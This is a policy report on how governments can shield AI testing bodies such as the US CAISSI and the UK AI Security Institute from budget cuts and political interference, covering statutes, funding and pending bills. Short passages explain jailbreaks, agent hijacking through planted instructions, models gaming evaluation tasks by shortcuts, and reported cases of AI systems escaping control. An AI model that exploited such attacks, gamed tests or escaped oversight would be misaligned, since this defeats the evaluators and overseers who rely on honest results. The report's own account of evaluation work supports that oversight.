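# How governments can protect AI testing bodies from budget cuts and political change

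## What government AI testing bodies do and how politics can reach them

A government AI testing body is a public organisation that evaluates advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. Its staff might check whether a model can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. Britain and the United States announced the first two such bodies in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have since set up organisations like the British one. Most of these bodies have no regulatory power to make a company hand over a model or withhold one from release, so their influence depends on what they find and whom they tell.

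Ministers or departments set up most government AI testing bodies by their own decision, and later ministers can rename, redirect or close them in the same way. Governments have long protected other public bodies from such changes with measures such as founding laws, guaranteed funding and limits on dismissing directors. How much each measure would help an AI testing body depends on what needs protecting.

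These are the main bodies as of early December 2026.

| Where | Current name | Founded | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) |
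| Japan | AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
| European Union | AI Office | 2024 | European Commission |

A testing body's host is the larger department or institute that it sits inside and depends on for staff, budget and legal powers. The host listed for Britain may be changing. The institute's website, where its directors published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), still listed DSIT as the host at the end of November, but an October press release from the Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), names a department for digital and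 culture beside the institute. The American body's name is recent. Until this year it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Unlike the other bodies, the EU's AI Office also helps to enforce a law, the EU's AI Act, against the companies whose models it examines.

### From access to report

Testing bodies need access to a model to evaluate it. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run the model. The strongest models mostly stay on their developers' servers, and a testing body needs the company's consent to examine one before release. The US centre works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.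 Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that a June 2026 executive order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a model before its release. The British institute has no legal power to compel access either, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that its access to unreleased models, which its whole way of working depends on, has been under threat.

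The evaluators then design tasks with checkable results to test for each concern. For hacking, they may give the model a practice network and a hidden file to retrieve, run it many times, and count how often it succeeds. They also attack the model's safeguards. In a jailbreak, a tester words a request so that the model answers something it should refuse. In agent hijacking, the tester plants malicious instructions in material that the model reads while doing a job for someone else. Evaluators also need to check the scores, because a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut that the task's designers did not intend. The US centre has written about such cheating on its research blog. To measure "uplift", the extra help a model gives a person towards a harmful goal, researchers compare volunteers who have the model with volunteers who do not. The methods for this are still unsettled, and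 in November 2026 the US centre released a draft on them for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is an example of the reports this process can produce. The 21-page assessment is dated 8 July 2026, about three weeks after the Chinese model's weights went online on 16 June. The centre judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and hacking abilities close to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Its safeguards seemed to resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than those of other Chinese open-weight models, but NIST (2026) adds in its summary that people who run such a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards anyway.

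The centre scores models on a single scale, on which every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so a gap of *d* points multiplies them by 10^(*d*/400). If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time, and one 100 points higher solves it about 64% of the time. The centre publishes margins of error for these scores, which cover chance variation but not the possibility that the tasks were poorly chosen.

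The British AI Security Institute also tested the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. It found that they matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The American comparison with Opus 4.6 implies a gap of about four months. Because the two bodies work under different governments, their similar results give some reason to trust both. Governments would lose this check if either body stopped testing or publishing.

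This work is expensive. Testing bodies compete with AI companies for evaluators, and some questions also require biologists or professional hackers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with attracting top technical talent to government at salaries below those in the private sector. Computing power is a recurring expense because each new model requires thousands of new runs, some of them long. Testing bodies also need cooperation from companies, which governments cannot buy. A developer may share an unreleased model because it trusts the people at the testing body, so losing even a few of them can put that access at risk.

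### Testing capacity and candour

A testing body can lose either its testing capacity or its candour without losing the other. *Testing capacity* means the staff, computing power, money and model access it needs to carry out evaluations. *Candour* means its ability and willingness to report findings that are unwelcome to ministers, legislators or companies.

Political pressure can stop a testing body from reporting candidly without reducing its capacity to test. Suppose the body finds that a new model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen. The model's developer is about to announce a large investment in the country, and the minister asks the body to keep the report to itself. If it complies, it still has its staff and computers, and its next evaluation goes ahead as planned. A body can also lose capacity while remaining free to publish. If companies stopped sharing unreleased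 models with the British institute, it could still publish whatever it liked, but only about models that anyone can already use.

Something close to the first case happened in Washington in June 2026, when officials told the US centre to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the new executive order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal expected the centre to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. There was a security argument for the pause, since officials were increasingly worried that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed test report might point people to those capabilities. A pause for that reason could be short and harmless. Five months later, however, the Associated Press still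 described the centre as having stopped publishing its research, in a story ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Publishing did not stop entirely after the reported order. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out well afterwards, on 17 July, and the draft on uplift followed in November. But neither is much of a test of candour, because a report on the strengths and weaknesses of a Chinese model embarrasses nobody in the American government, and a paper on methods contains no verdict on any company's product. A better test would be the publication of a critical report on a leading American model against the wishes of the White House or the developer.

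### The routes of political pressure

The most direct political threat to a testing body is abolition. If a president, minister or department set up the body without its own act of the legislature, an executive decision can also end it. The usual defence is to make it a statutory body, with its existence or duties set out in an act, so that ministers need the legislature's agreement to close it.

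A government can also keep the body but change its mission. The US centre's official tasks now include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and serving as industry's main point of contact in government. The point-of-contact wording was added when the centre was renamed in June 2025, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee at the time. A less visible way to change the body's role is to give its work to other agencies. The June 2026 order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models, and some officials thought this duplicated the centre's work, Gizmodo reported. Duties written into law are the main barrier to such changes. A host agency with its own settled technical mission may also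 help, as may an institution that depends on the body's work and will complain if it stops. The centre has begun to build such a relationship by agreeing to support evaluations for the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, when agencies purchase AI. In Britain, the pressure may instead be to make the institute a regulator. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position while calls for regulation grow louder. Becoming a regulator would give it legal force but might make companies warier of showing it their models.

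Cutting a testing body's budget is a slower way to weaken it and attracts less attention. The body can keep its name and mission but shrink until it tests one model where it used to test five. According to ABC News, the US centre already gets only about an eighth of the funding its British counterpart does. To protect against cuts, governments use multi-year funding, which commits or plans money beyond a single budget year, and ring-fenced funding, which may go only to a named body or purpose. A levy, a compulsory charge on an industry, makes the body even less dependent on budget negotiations but ties it financially to the companies it tests.

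Politics can also reach testing bodies through their staff. In April 2026 the US centre's new director was dismissed within days of his appointment. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. The standard safeguards are fixed terms and for-cause protection, a rule that an official may be removed only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty. These would have covered the dismissal, but they don't prevent resignations, unfilled posts or the gradual loss of junior staff. In Britain, central government announces the institute's senior appointments. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) also named Leung security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Her second role may well help the institute's findings reach senior decision-makers, but it also means that she advises the government that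 receives the institute's results while holding a post at the institute.

A government can limit a testing body's candour most directly by controlling what it publishes, which needs no change to the law, the budget or the staff. A legal right to publish is the obvious defence. Keeping the body separate from any regulator may also help, because its findings then don't reflect on a regulator's own enforcement record. Without a legal right to publish, outsiders have to ask for the findings to be released. Some have, including Ted Budd, a senator from the president's own Republican Party. He asked the White House to let CAISI's research out "to the extent possible", in a letter reproduced in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued partly that open findings help American researchers and partly that CAISI's public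 work exposes flaws in Chinese models.

Requests for information have not achieved much so far. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration, which then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained in an October letter that the Commerce Department, the centre's parent, had not formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding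 Oversight Requests*, 2026). This is one party's account, and the requests concern the department as a whole, but it suggests that a duty to report to the legislature is worth little if the host department can ignore legislators' requests.

### Who decides the money

In the United States, Congress creates a body and funds it through separate acts. An *authorisation* sets up an agency or programme, gives it duties, and often names a sum that Congress may later provide. An *appropriation* is permission to spend, which Congress grants most agencies one year at a time. If Congress authorises $50 million for a testing body but appropriates $10 million, the body has $10 million. If Congress appropriates nothing, the body still exists in law but cannot hire anyone, so founding a body by statute does not secure its funding. Congress can also appropriate money to a host agency for broad purposes,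 and the agency can spend part of it on a unit that no authorising act mentions. This is how bodies created by the executive branch can operate.

Britain plans its spending further ahead. Every few years the Treasury runs a spending review, in which it negotiates with each department and sets multi-year limits on the department's spending, one for day-to-day costs and another for investment such as buildings and computers. Parliament still votes the money annually. Unless the Treasury reserves a sum for a particular purpose, ministers and officials in each department decide how to divide the money. A testing body inside a department therefore competes with every other programme there, and it can lose funding in an internal planning round that Parliament never debates. The multi-year limits make planning easier, but a new government can hold a new review and change them.

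### The cost of protection

Each of these protections takes some power away from politicians whom voters can remove, yet someone must be able to correct a testing body when it is wrong. Multi-year funding leaves the next government less to spend on its own priorities. A director whom ministers cannot easily dismiss may keep focusing on outdated risks, or grow too friendly with the companies whose cooperation the body needs, and bad judgement may not be grounds for removal unless it amounts to neglect.

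Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked officials at the US centre to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be softened to suit the technology industry. ABC News notes that others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could turn out to be right, since the centre could gain prominence and money while becoming less candid about its findings.

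One way to ease the conflict is to distinguish political decisions made before testing from those made after it. Choosing which risks a body studies and how much to spend on them is a normal part of democratic government. Deciding after the tests whether to publish the results is harder to defend, because they may embarrass the government. Some findings would help an attacker, though, so someone has to decide which ones to withhold. Under the June 2026 order, the director of the NSA decides when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers. The director may be well placed to judge the danger of disclosure, but serves under the president whose policies a finding might call into question.

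## Creation by statute or by executive decision

Ministers can create a testing body by their own decision and have it working within months. Creating one through an act of the legislature takes longer but makes it harder to close. A founding document may also define the body's mission, powers, duties and reporting lines, or leave these to the government of the day.

### What each route settles

An American executive order is an instruction from the president to the departments. It must rest on the Constitution or an existing statute, so it cannot give a testing body powers that its host lacks or money that Congress has not appropriated. The next president can revoke it with a signature. The June 2026 order on AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), ends with clauses, standard in modern orders, that make its tasks depend on available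 appropriations, preserve departments' legal authority, and give nobody a right to enforce the order in court.

A cabinet secretary can announce a new unit inside a department and run it under the department's general powers, and may not need an order to do so.

An act of Congress can settle far more than an executive decision. It can order a department to establish the body, and it can specify the body's host, duties, annual reporting requirements and powers over companies. Repeal takes a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, and in the Senate most bills first need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. These hurdles protect an existing body, but they also make it hard to create one by statute. An act can also create duties that courts will enforce when someone with a right to sue brings a case.

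How well an act protects a body depends largely on whether it says a minister "shall" or "may" run it. If it says "shall", closing the body breaks the law, but if it says "may", the minister can close the body without amending the act.

British statutes give weaker protection than American ones, because a British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and can repeal an act if it is willing to spend the parliamentary time. The main benefit to a British body of having its own act is that abolishing the body takes longer and involves a public argument that ministers might prefer to avoid.

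Congress can also mention a body in an annual spending law without establishing it. For fiscal 2026, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the US centre, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This recognises the centre only for that fiscal year, and the
words "up to" mean it could receive less than $10 million.

### From Executive Order 14110 to CAISI

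Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told NIST to write guidelines for evaluating advanced models, including by red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The order also invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. It used those powers to require any company training a model with more than 10^26 calculations to tell the government and share the results of its red-team tests.

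The Commerce Department announced an AI safety institute two days after the order, which had not mentioned one. NIST was to use the institute to carry out its new tasks. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The agreements were voluntary and did not rely on the Defense Production Act.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another, directing officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

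The revocation ended the reporting requirement for large models. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make those reports quarterly, but never finalized it. The revocation also ended the White House's instructions to NIST to write guidelines by set deadlines. The institute remained because the order had not created it. NIST's authority to work on AI predates the order and comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which added a section on the subject to US law, according to the code notes copied by CustomsMobile. Under that section, NIST supports research on measuring AI systems, helps develop voluntary standards and maintains a framework for managing AI risks. A testing unit fits comfortably within those tasks.

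The 2020 act does not require NIST to have such a unit, however, so the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, could legally have dissolved the institute and passed its work to NIST's laboratories. Instead he kept it, and in June 2025 he renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and criticised the use of national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre's evaluations were now to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The phrase "demonstrable risks" is still on NIST's page about the centre.

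Much of the testing work continued. The centre has since signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The earlier partnerships were renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives, according to the same article. The change of government therefore reduced the centre's control over its own purpose more than its access to models. This outcome was partly luck, since the new secretary wanted evaluations of foreign models and a contact point for industry, and an existing team could provide both.

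Executive decisions, which need no vote in Congress, have continued to reshape the centre. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), and the centre took its third name in less than three years. Two weeks later, The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

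### The bills to put the centre into law

Members of both parties have been trying to establish the centre by statute since 2024. That year's Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill led by Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, would have written the AI Safety Institute into law. The Senate commerce committee approved it in July 2024. In September the House science committee approved its own bill, which would have named the body the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. In October more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged Congress to authorise the institute before the end of the year. Congress did not, and both bills lapsed in early January 2025, less than three weeks before the revocation.

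In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a compulsory testing programme at the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that release advanced models without taking part. This would solve the problem of access, which the bills for the NIST centre leave up to the companies, but it would make the testing body much closer to a regulator.

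Senators Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill on 26 February 2026. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026) presents it as a way to promote voluntary standards and speed up innovation. Under the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), the centre's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. Its 17 listed functions would range from examining safeguards against chemical and biological threats to keeping a list of high-priority occupations for training. The founding section specifies no funding amount or end date, so the centre would be permanent but would depend on whatever Congress or NIST gave it each year.

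The *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced by the Democrat Ted Lieu, followed in April. It combines many AI measures and opens with a section on the centre. According to a summary on the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026), the centre's purpose would be standards and best practices for the reliability, robustness, security and safety of AI. The tracker lists the bill as in committee.

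The most ambitious text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is still a discussion draft, released in June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have the commerce secretary set up a centre and appoint its director but, unlike the other texts, it does not say that the centre must sit inside NIST. The centre would evaluate American and foreign systems, track competitors' progress, and analyse licensed private auditors' reports on AI developers. It would have $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft also has a provision far more contentious than the centre, which would override state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*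 (2026).

Obernolte also put the centre into a separate bill, which has moved furthest. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST to measure the risks of AI systems, share information about them between companies and agencies, and keep the United States in the lead. The centre would have no regulatory power. The bill authorises $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032, twice the ceiling for 2026, but the whole section expires five years after enactment. If the president signed it in the spring of 2027, the centre would lose its legal basis in the spring of 2032, partway through the last fiscal year of authorised funding.

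The House science committee approved this bill, H.R. 9363, unanimously on 25 June 2026. Roll Call reports that Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap of 15 experts the centre could hire outside normal civil service pay rules. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want the amount to endanger the bill's progress. AIP's page on the bill, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no step after the committee vote.

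Any of these bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and the sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, which puts Cantwell in line to chair the Senate commerce committee. In October she unveiled a wider plan, a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill in September.

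The centre has not divided the parties much, so its prospects in Congress look fairly good, perhaps as part of a larger AI bill. But a dispute over another part of that bill, such as state laws or liability, could block the whole package. President Trump would also have to sign the bill, and his administration has been drawing the centre closer to the White House rather than giving it more independence.

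### What the leading bill would have prevented

One way to judge the protection Obernolte's bill offers is to suppose it had been law since the start of 2025 and compare the House text with what happened next.

Abolishing the centre would have been illegal for five years. The administration did not try to abolish it, but the possibility that it could may have affected how freely staff spoke and how long they planned to stay. The centre would also have kept its legal name, even if officials used another in press releases. It would have had a legal duty to evaluate frontier systems from both the United States and its adversaries, so an administration that wanted reports only on Chinese models would have had to ignore the duty to evaluate American ones.

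The bill would not have prevented the dismissal of the director in April 2026, because it gives the director no fixed term and no protection from removal. It requires only that the director have suitable experience.

Obernolte's bill might have helped the centre a little had it been law when the June 2026 order gave classified testing of models' hacking skills to other agencies. The order's Federal Register text lists the commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, only as someone to consult, and does not mention the centre. Under the bill, the centre's director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. But the bill would not give the centre sole responsibility for any kind of test, so the president could still set up a second testing programme elsewhere.

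The plan to move officials to the White House would also be hard to challenge. The bill places the centre in NIST but lets the director report directly to the White House science office, one of the two offices that would receive the staff. A lawyer could argue that moving the centre's leaders out of NIST defeats the purpose of placing it there. The administration could answer that the leaders were only coordinating.

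The most revealing case is the pause in publication, which the bill might not have prevented. Under the heading "optional publication", the director "may" release an evaluation, "as the Director determines appropriate". The choice is the director's, not the secretary's, so a director who wanted to publish would have some legal basis for doing so. But the secretary appoints the director and could replace them. The bill requires the department to report evaluation findings only to two committees of Congress, once a year, as part of a general assessment of new capabilities and international competition.

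The bill's confidentiality rules could further limit the centre's candour. Information a company shares with the centre may not become public without the company's consent. It is unclear whether this covers the centre's own test results on a model a company has lent it. If it does, the developer of a leading American model could veto an unfavourable report, while a Chinese company whose weights are free to download could not. Under the stricter Senate bill, the company decides what counts as confidential, only the company and the centre may see that material, and the centre may release information from it only in aggregated form with identifying details removed.

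Such rules exist because access is voluntary, and companies would share less if they feared that their secrets would leak. But Congress could protect trade secrets and still require the centre to publish its conclusions. As they stand, both bills do more to help the centre survive than to make it speak openly.

### Britain's institute without an act

Britain also founded its institute without legislation. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI models. In November, around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, ministers turned it into the AI Safety Institute. Passing an act first would probably have taken most of a year, and several generations of models would have gone untested in that time.

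In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the UK's new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. Parliament did not vote on the new name, the change of focus or the new team. The work changed less than the new name suggests, since the institute had already spent much of its effort on weapons and hacking.

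Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In November 2024, Kyle said that a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but do not run day to day. The government had not introduced the bill by the end of 2025, and the agreements remained voluntary in 2026. Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill to create an AI authority, but such bills rarely pass without government support, and his would set up a coordinating regulator instead of protecting the institute.

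Neither the British institute nor the American centre has a statutory basis, but the British one has far more money, and no order for it to stop publishing has come to light. A testing body founded by executive decision can therefore be strong, but its strength depends on current support in government. The British institute has kept that support through two changes of prime minister, including one change of party.

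### South Korea's permissive statute

South Korea has gone further in law than either country. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the act came into force on 22 January 2026. Article 12 provides, in English translation, that the minister of science "may operate" an AI Safety Institute to protect people's "lives, bodies and property" from the risks of AI and to maintain trust in it. The institute's statutory tasks include defining and analysing risks, studying policy, researching methods and criteria for evaluating safety, working on standards and cooperating with other countries. The government may contribute to the institute's costs, within the limits of its budget.

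The institute had opened in November 2024, a month before the vote, so the act recognised an existing body. That recognition is useful because a minister who wanted the institute to work on something quite different would have to explain why it was neglecting its listed tasks, and its staff can cite the article when they ask for money.

Article 12 makes both the institute's operation and its funding optional, so a minister could close it without amending the act. The article lists research on how to evaluate models among the institute's tasks, but it does not require the institute to publish results or to test any particular model before release. Elsewhere, the act requires developers of the largest systems to assess and reduce risks and to report on this to the ministry. That requirement may protect the institute better than Article 12 does, because the ministry needs someone who can judge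 the reports as long as they keep arriving.

### A statutory body without money

Creating a body by statute does not guarantee that it will be funded, as the US Chemical Safety Board shows. Congress created the board in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 to investigate serious chemical accidents, modeling it on the federal board that investigates plane crashes. The act gave it five members, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, and a duty to "report to the public in writing" on the causes of accidents. The Clinton administration then decided not to fund it and to leave the investigations to the existing environmental and workplace safety agencies. The board began work only in January 1998, after Congress provided $4 million for that fiscal year.

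The board therefore existed in law for more than seven years without investigating anything, and no one broke the 1990 act. A working body can also lose its funding while its statute remains in force. Congress stopped funding its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 but never repealed the act that created it.

Later attempts to close the board make the statute look more valuable. The first Trump administration repeatedly proposed budgets that would have eliminated the board, but Congress funded it each time. In 2025 the second Trump administration again asked Congress to give it no operating money, and proposed closing it by the end of September 2026. A president who wants to close a statutory body by cutting off its funding has to ask Congress publicly every year, which gives the body's defenders time to organise. The board's defenders included unions and some of the chemical companies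 it investigates. A body created by executive decision may be closed without such warning.

Even while Congress was funding it, the board had only one of the five members the act provides for from May 2020 until new members joined in early 2022. A president can leave seats empty by not nominating anyone, even when an act creates them.

The courts did eventually enforce one of the board's duties. The 1990 act required it to issue a rule on how companies must report accidental chemical releases. It had still not done so when environmental groups sued, and in February 2019 a federal judge gave it a year to comply. The board issued the rule in February 2020, nearly thirty years after the act. If a testing body had a similar duty to publish, people could at least sue it for failing to do so, or sue a minister who prevented it, but they would have no such grounds if publication were optional.

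The dismantling of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) shows that a president might not wait for Congress before closing an agency. A 1961 executive order set USAID up, and Congress gave it a basis in law in 1998. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled most of its programmes and dismissed most of its staff, and in July it moved what remained into the State Department, although Congress had not passed an act to abolish the agency. Lawsuits delayed parts of this but did not save USAID. It was a much larger and more controversial target than a testing centre with $10 million a year, but a small technical team could disperse in weeks, long before a court ruled. An order to reinstate the team would not bring back people who had taken jobs at AI companies.

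A statute therefore seems to protect a testing body best against a government that is indifferent or mildly hostile and wants to avoid a fight. It protects much less against a government that is willing to break up the body and defend the decision in court afterwards.

### Whether an early statute freezes the mission

Some supporters of government testing doubt that the testing body should have a statute yet. The science is young, and a law that lists today's concerns may bind the body to them for decades. Amending an act takes nearly as much effort as passing one, so the body's duties could become outdated as the risks change.

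The American bills give this worry some support. One function in the Senate bill covers watermarks and other ways of detecting AI-generated content, a leading concern when its sponsors wrote the first version in 2024. Obernolte's bill lists seven security threats, including jailbreaks, data leaks and tampering with models, but not a model escaping its developer's control. By September 2026, reports of systems escaping control were alarming enough that Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to ABC News.

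Officials can revise a technical threshold in an executive order or regulation in months, but a threshold in an act stays until Congress amends it. The Great American AI Act draft defines a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10^26 calculations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. If they cut the requirement to a tenth, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 calculations could do what one trained with 2 × 10^26 did before, yet it would fall below the threshold.

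The usual reply is that a statute can fix a body's functions and leave its methods open. The Chemical Safety Board's duty to find and publish the causes of accidents is as usable now as it was in 1990, although the chemical industry and its technology have changed. An AI statute might similarly require a body to test the most capable models for severe risks and publish its conclusions, without naming the risks or the tests. Obernolte's standalone bill partly follows this approach. It leaves the definition of a "covered frontier system" to NIST and the centre's director, who would have 180 days to publish one and could update it later. It also lets the director evaluate any other relevant system.

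This reply is convincing on technical matters, but a director under political pressure could use the flexibility to define covered systems so narrowly that few American models qualified, or to decide that the most embarrassing risks were not relevant. Vague duties are also harder to enforce in court. It is probably safer to give officials discretion over which methods and thresholds to use, but little or none over whether to test leading domestic models and whether to report the conclusions. The bills now before Congress get the discretion over methods and thresholds roughly right, but they also leave officials discretion over reporting, where a government could most easily abuse it.

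An expiry date also addresses the fear that a statute will freeze a body's mission, and the five-year limit in Obernolte's bill would force Congress to look at the centre again. But it reverses the advantage that a statute normally gives, because opponents would only have to block the centre's renewal instead of assembling a majority to abolish it. Congress could get most of the benefit by requiring an independent review after five years and leaving the centre in place unless it voted otherwise.

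## Placement inside a host agency: NIST, DSIT, ETRI, IPA and the European Commission

A testing body inside a host agency, whether created by an act or by a minister, depends partly on decisions about the whole agency. Those decisions are often made without considering AI at all.

### What a host supplies and what it controls

A unit inside a host agency normally cannot sign contracts, own equipment or go to court itself, but the host usually can, because it has legal personality or belongs to a body that does. The host also runs the payroll, buys computing time through an existing purchasing office, and sponsors staff for security clearances, which people cannot apply for on their own. A new organisation might need its first year or two to set all this up. The host's reputation helps too, since a company may be more comfortable showing an unreleased model to an agency that has kept commercial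 secrets for decades than to a six-month-old institute.

The same arrangement gives the host control over the unit. The office that pays salaries also decides how many posts the unit gets and on what pay scale. The unit's budget is a line in the host's budget, and managers can often change it during the year. The host's leaders set priorities, and its lawyers and press officers usually have to clear a report before it is published. A unit that objects has few options, because it generally can't sue an organisation it is legally part of.

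The table shows who holds the main controls over each unit.

| Unit and host | Who appoints the head | Who sets staff numbers and pay | Who approves the budget | Who could move or dissolve the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre, in NIST | Commerce secretary, subject to the White House | NIST and Commerce, within federal pay scales and White House hiring limits | Commerce, the White House budget office, then Congress every year | Commerce secretary, after notifying Congress |
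| UK AI Security Institute, in DSIT | Senior officials and ministers | DSIT, within Treasury and Cabinet Office controls | DSIT's ministers, within limits set by the Treasury and voted by Parliament | Technology secretary or prime minister |
| South Korean AI Safety Institute, in ETRI | ETRI, under the science ministry's supervision | ETRI, under its research council and the ministry | Science and finance ministries, then the National Assembly | Science minister |
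| Japanese AI Safety Institute, in IPA | IPA, in consultation with ministries | IPA, within a plan its ministry approves | Economy and finance ministries, then the Diet | The ministries that set it up |
| EU AI Office, in the Commission | European Commission | Commission for numbers, EU staff law for pay | European Parliament and national governments | Commission, though its duties under the AI Act would remain |

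### NIST and the layers above it

NIST, founded in 1901, maintains national measurement standards for quantities such as time and mass, and writes technical guidelines that companies mostly follow voluntarily. The president appoints its director with the Senate's consent. The testing centre is separate from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which has its own AI programme, as a March presentation by NIST (2026) shows.

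NIST's budget request must fit the priorities of the commerce secretary and then those of the White House budget office before the House and Senate write their own versions (NIST, 2026). Reorganising the agency is easier, because the department can notify Congress without asking for a vote. In April it notified the appropriations subcommittees of a reorganisation, which is reflected in the proposed organisation chart in NIST's request for fiscal 2027, the year that began in October 2026. Appropriators who object to such a change can still respond in the next spending bill.

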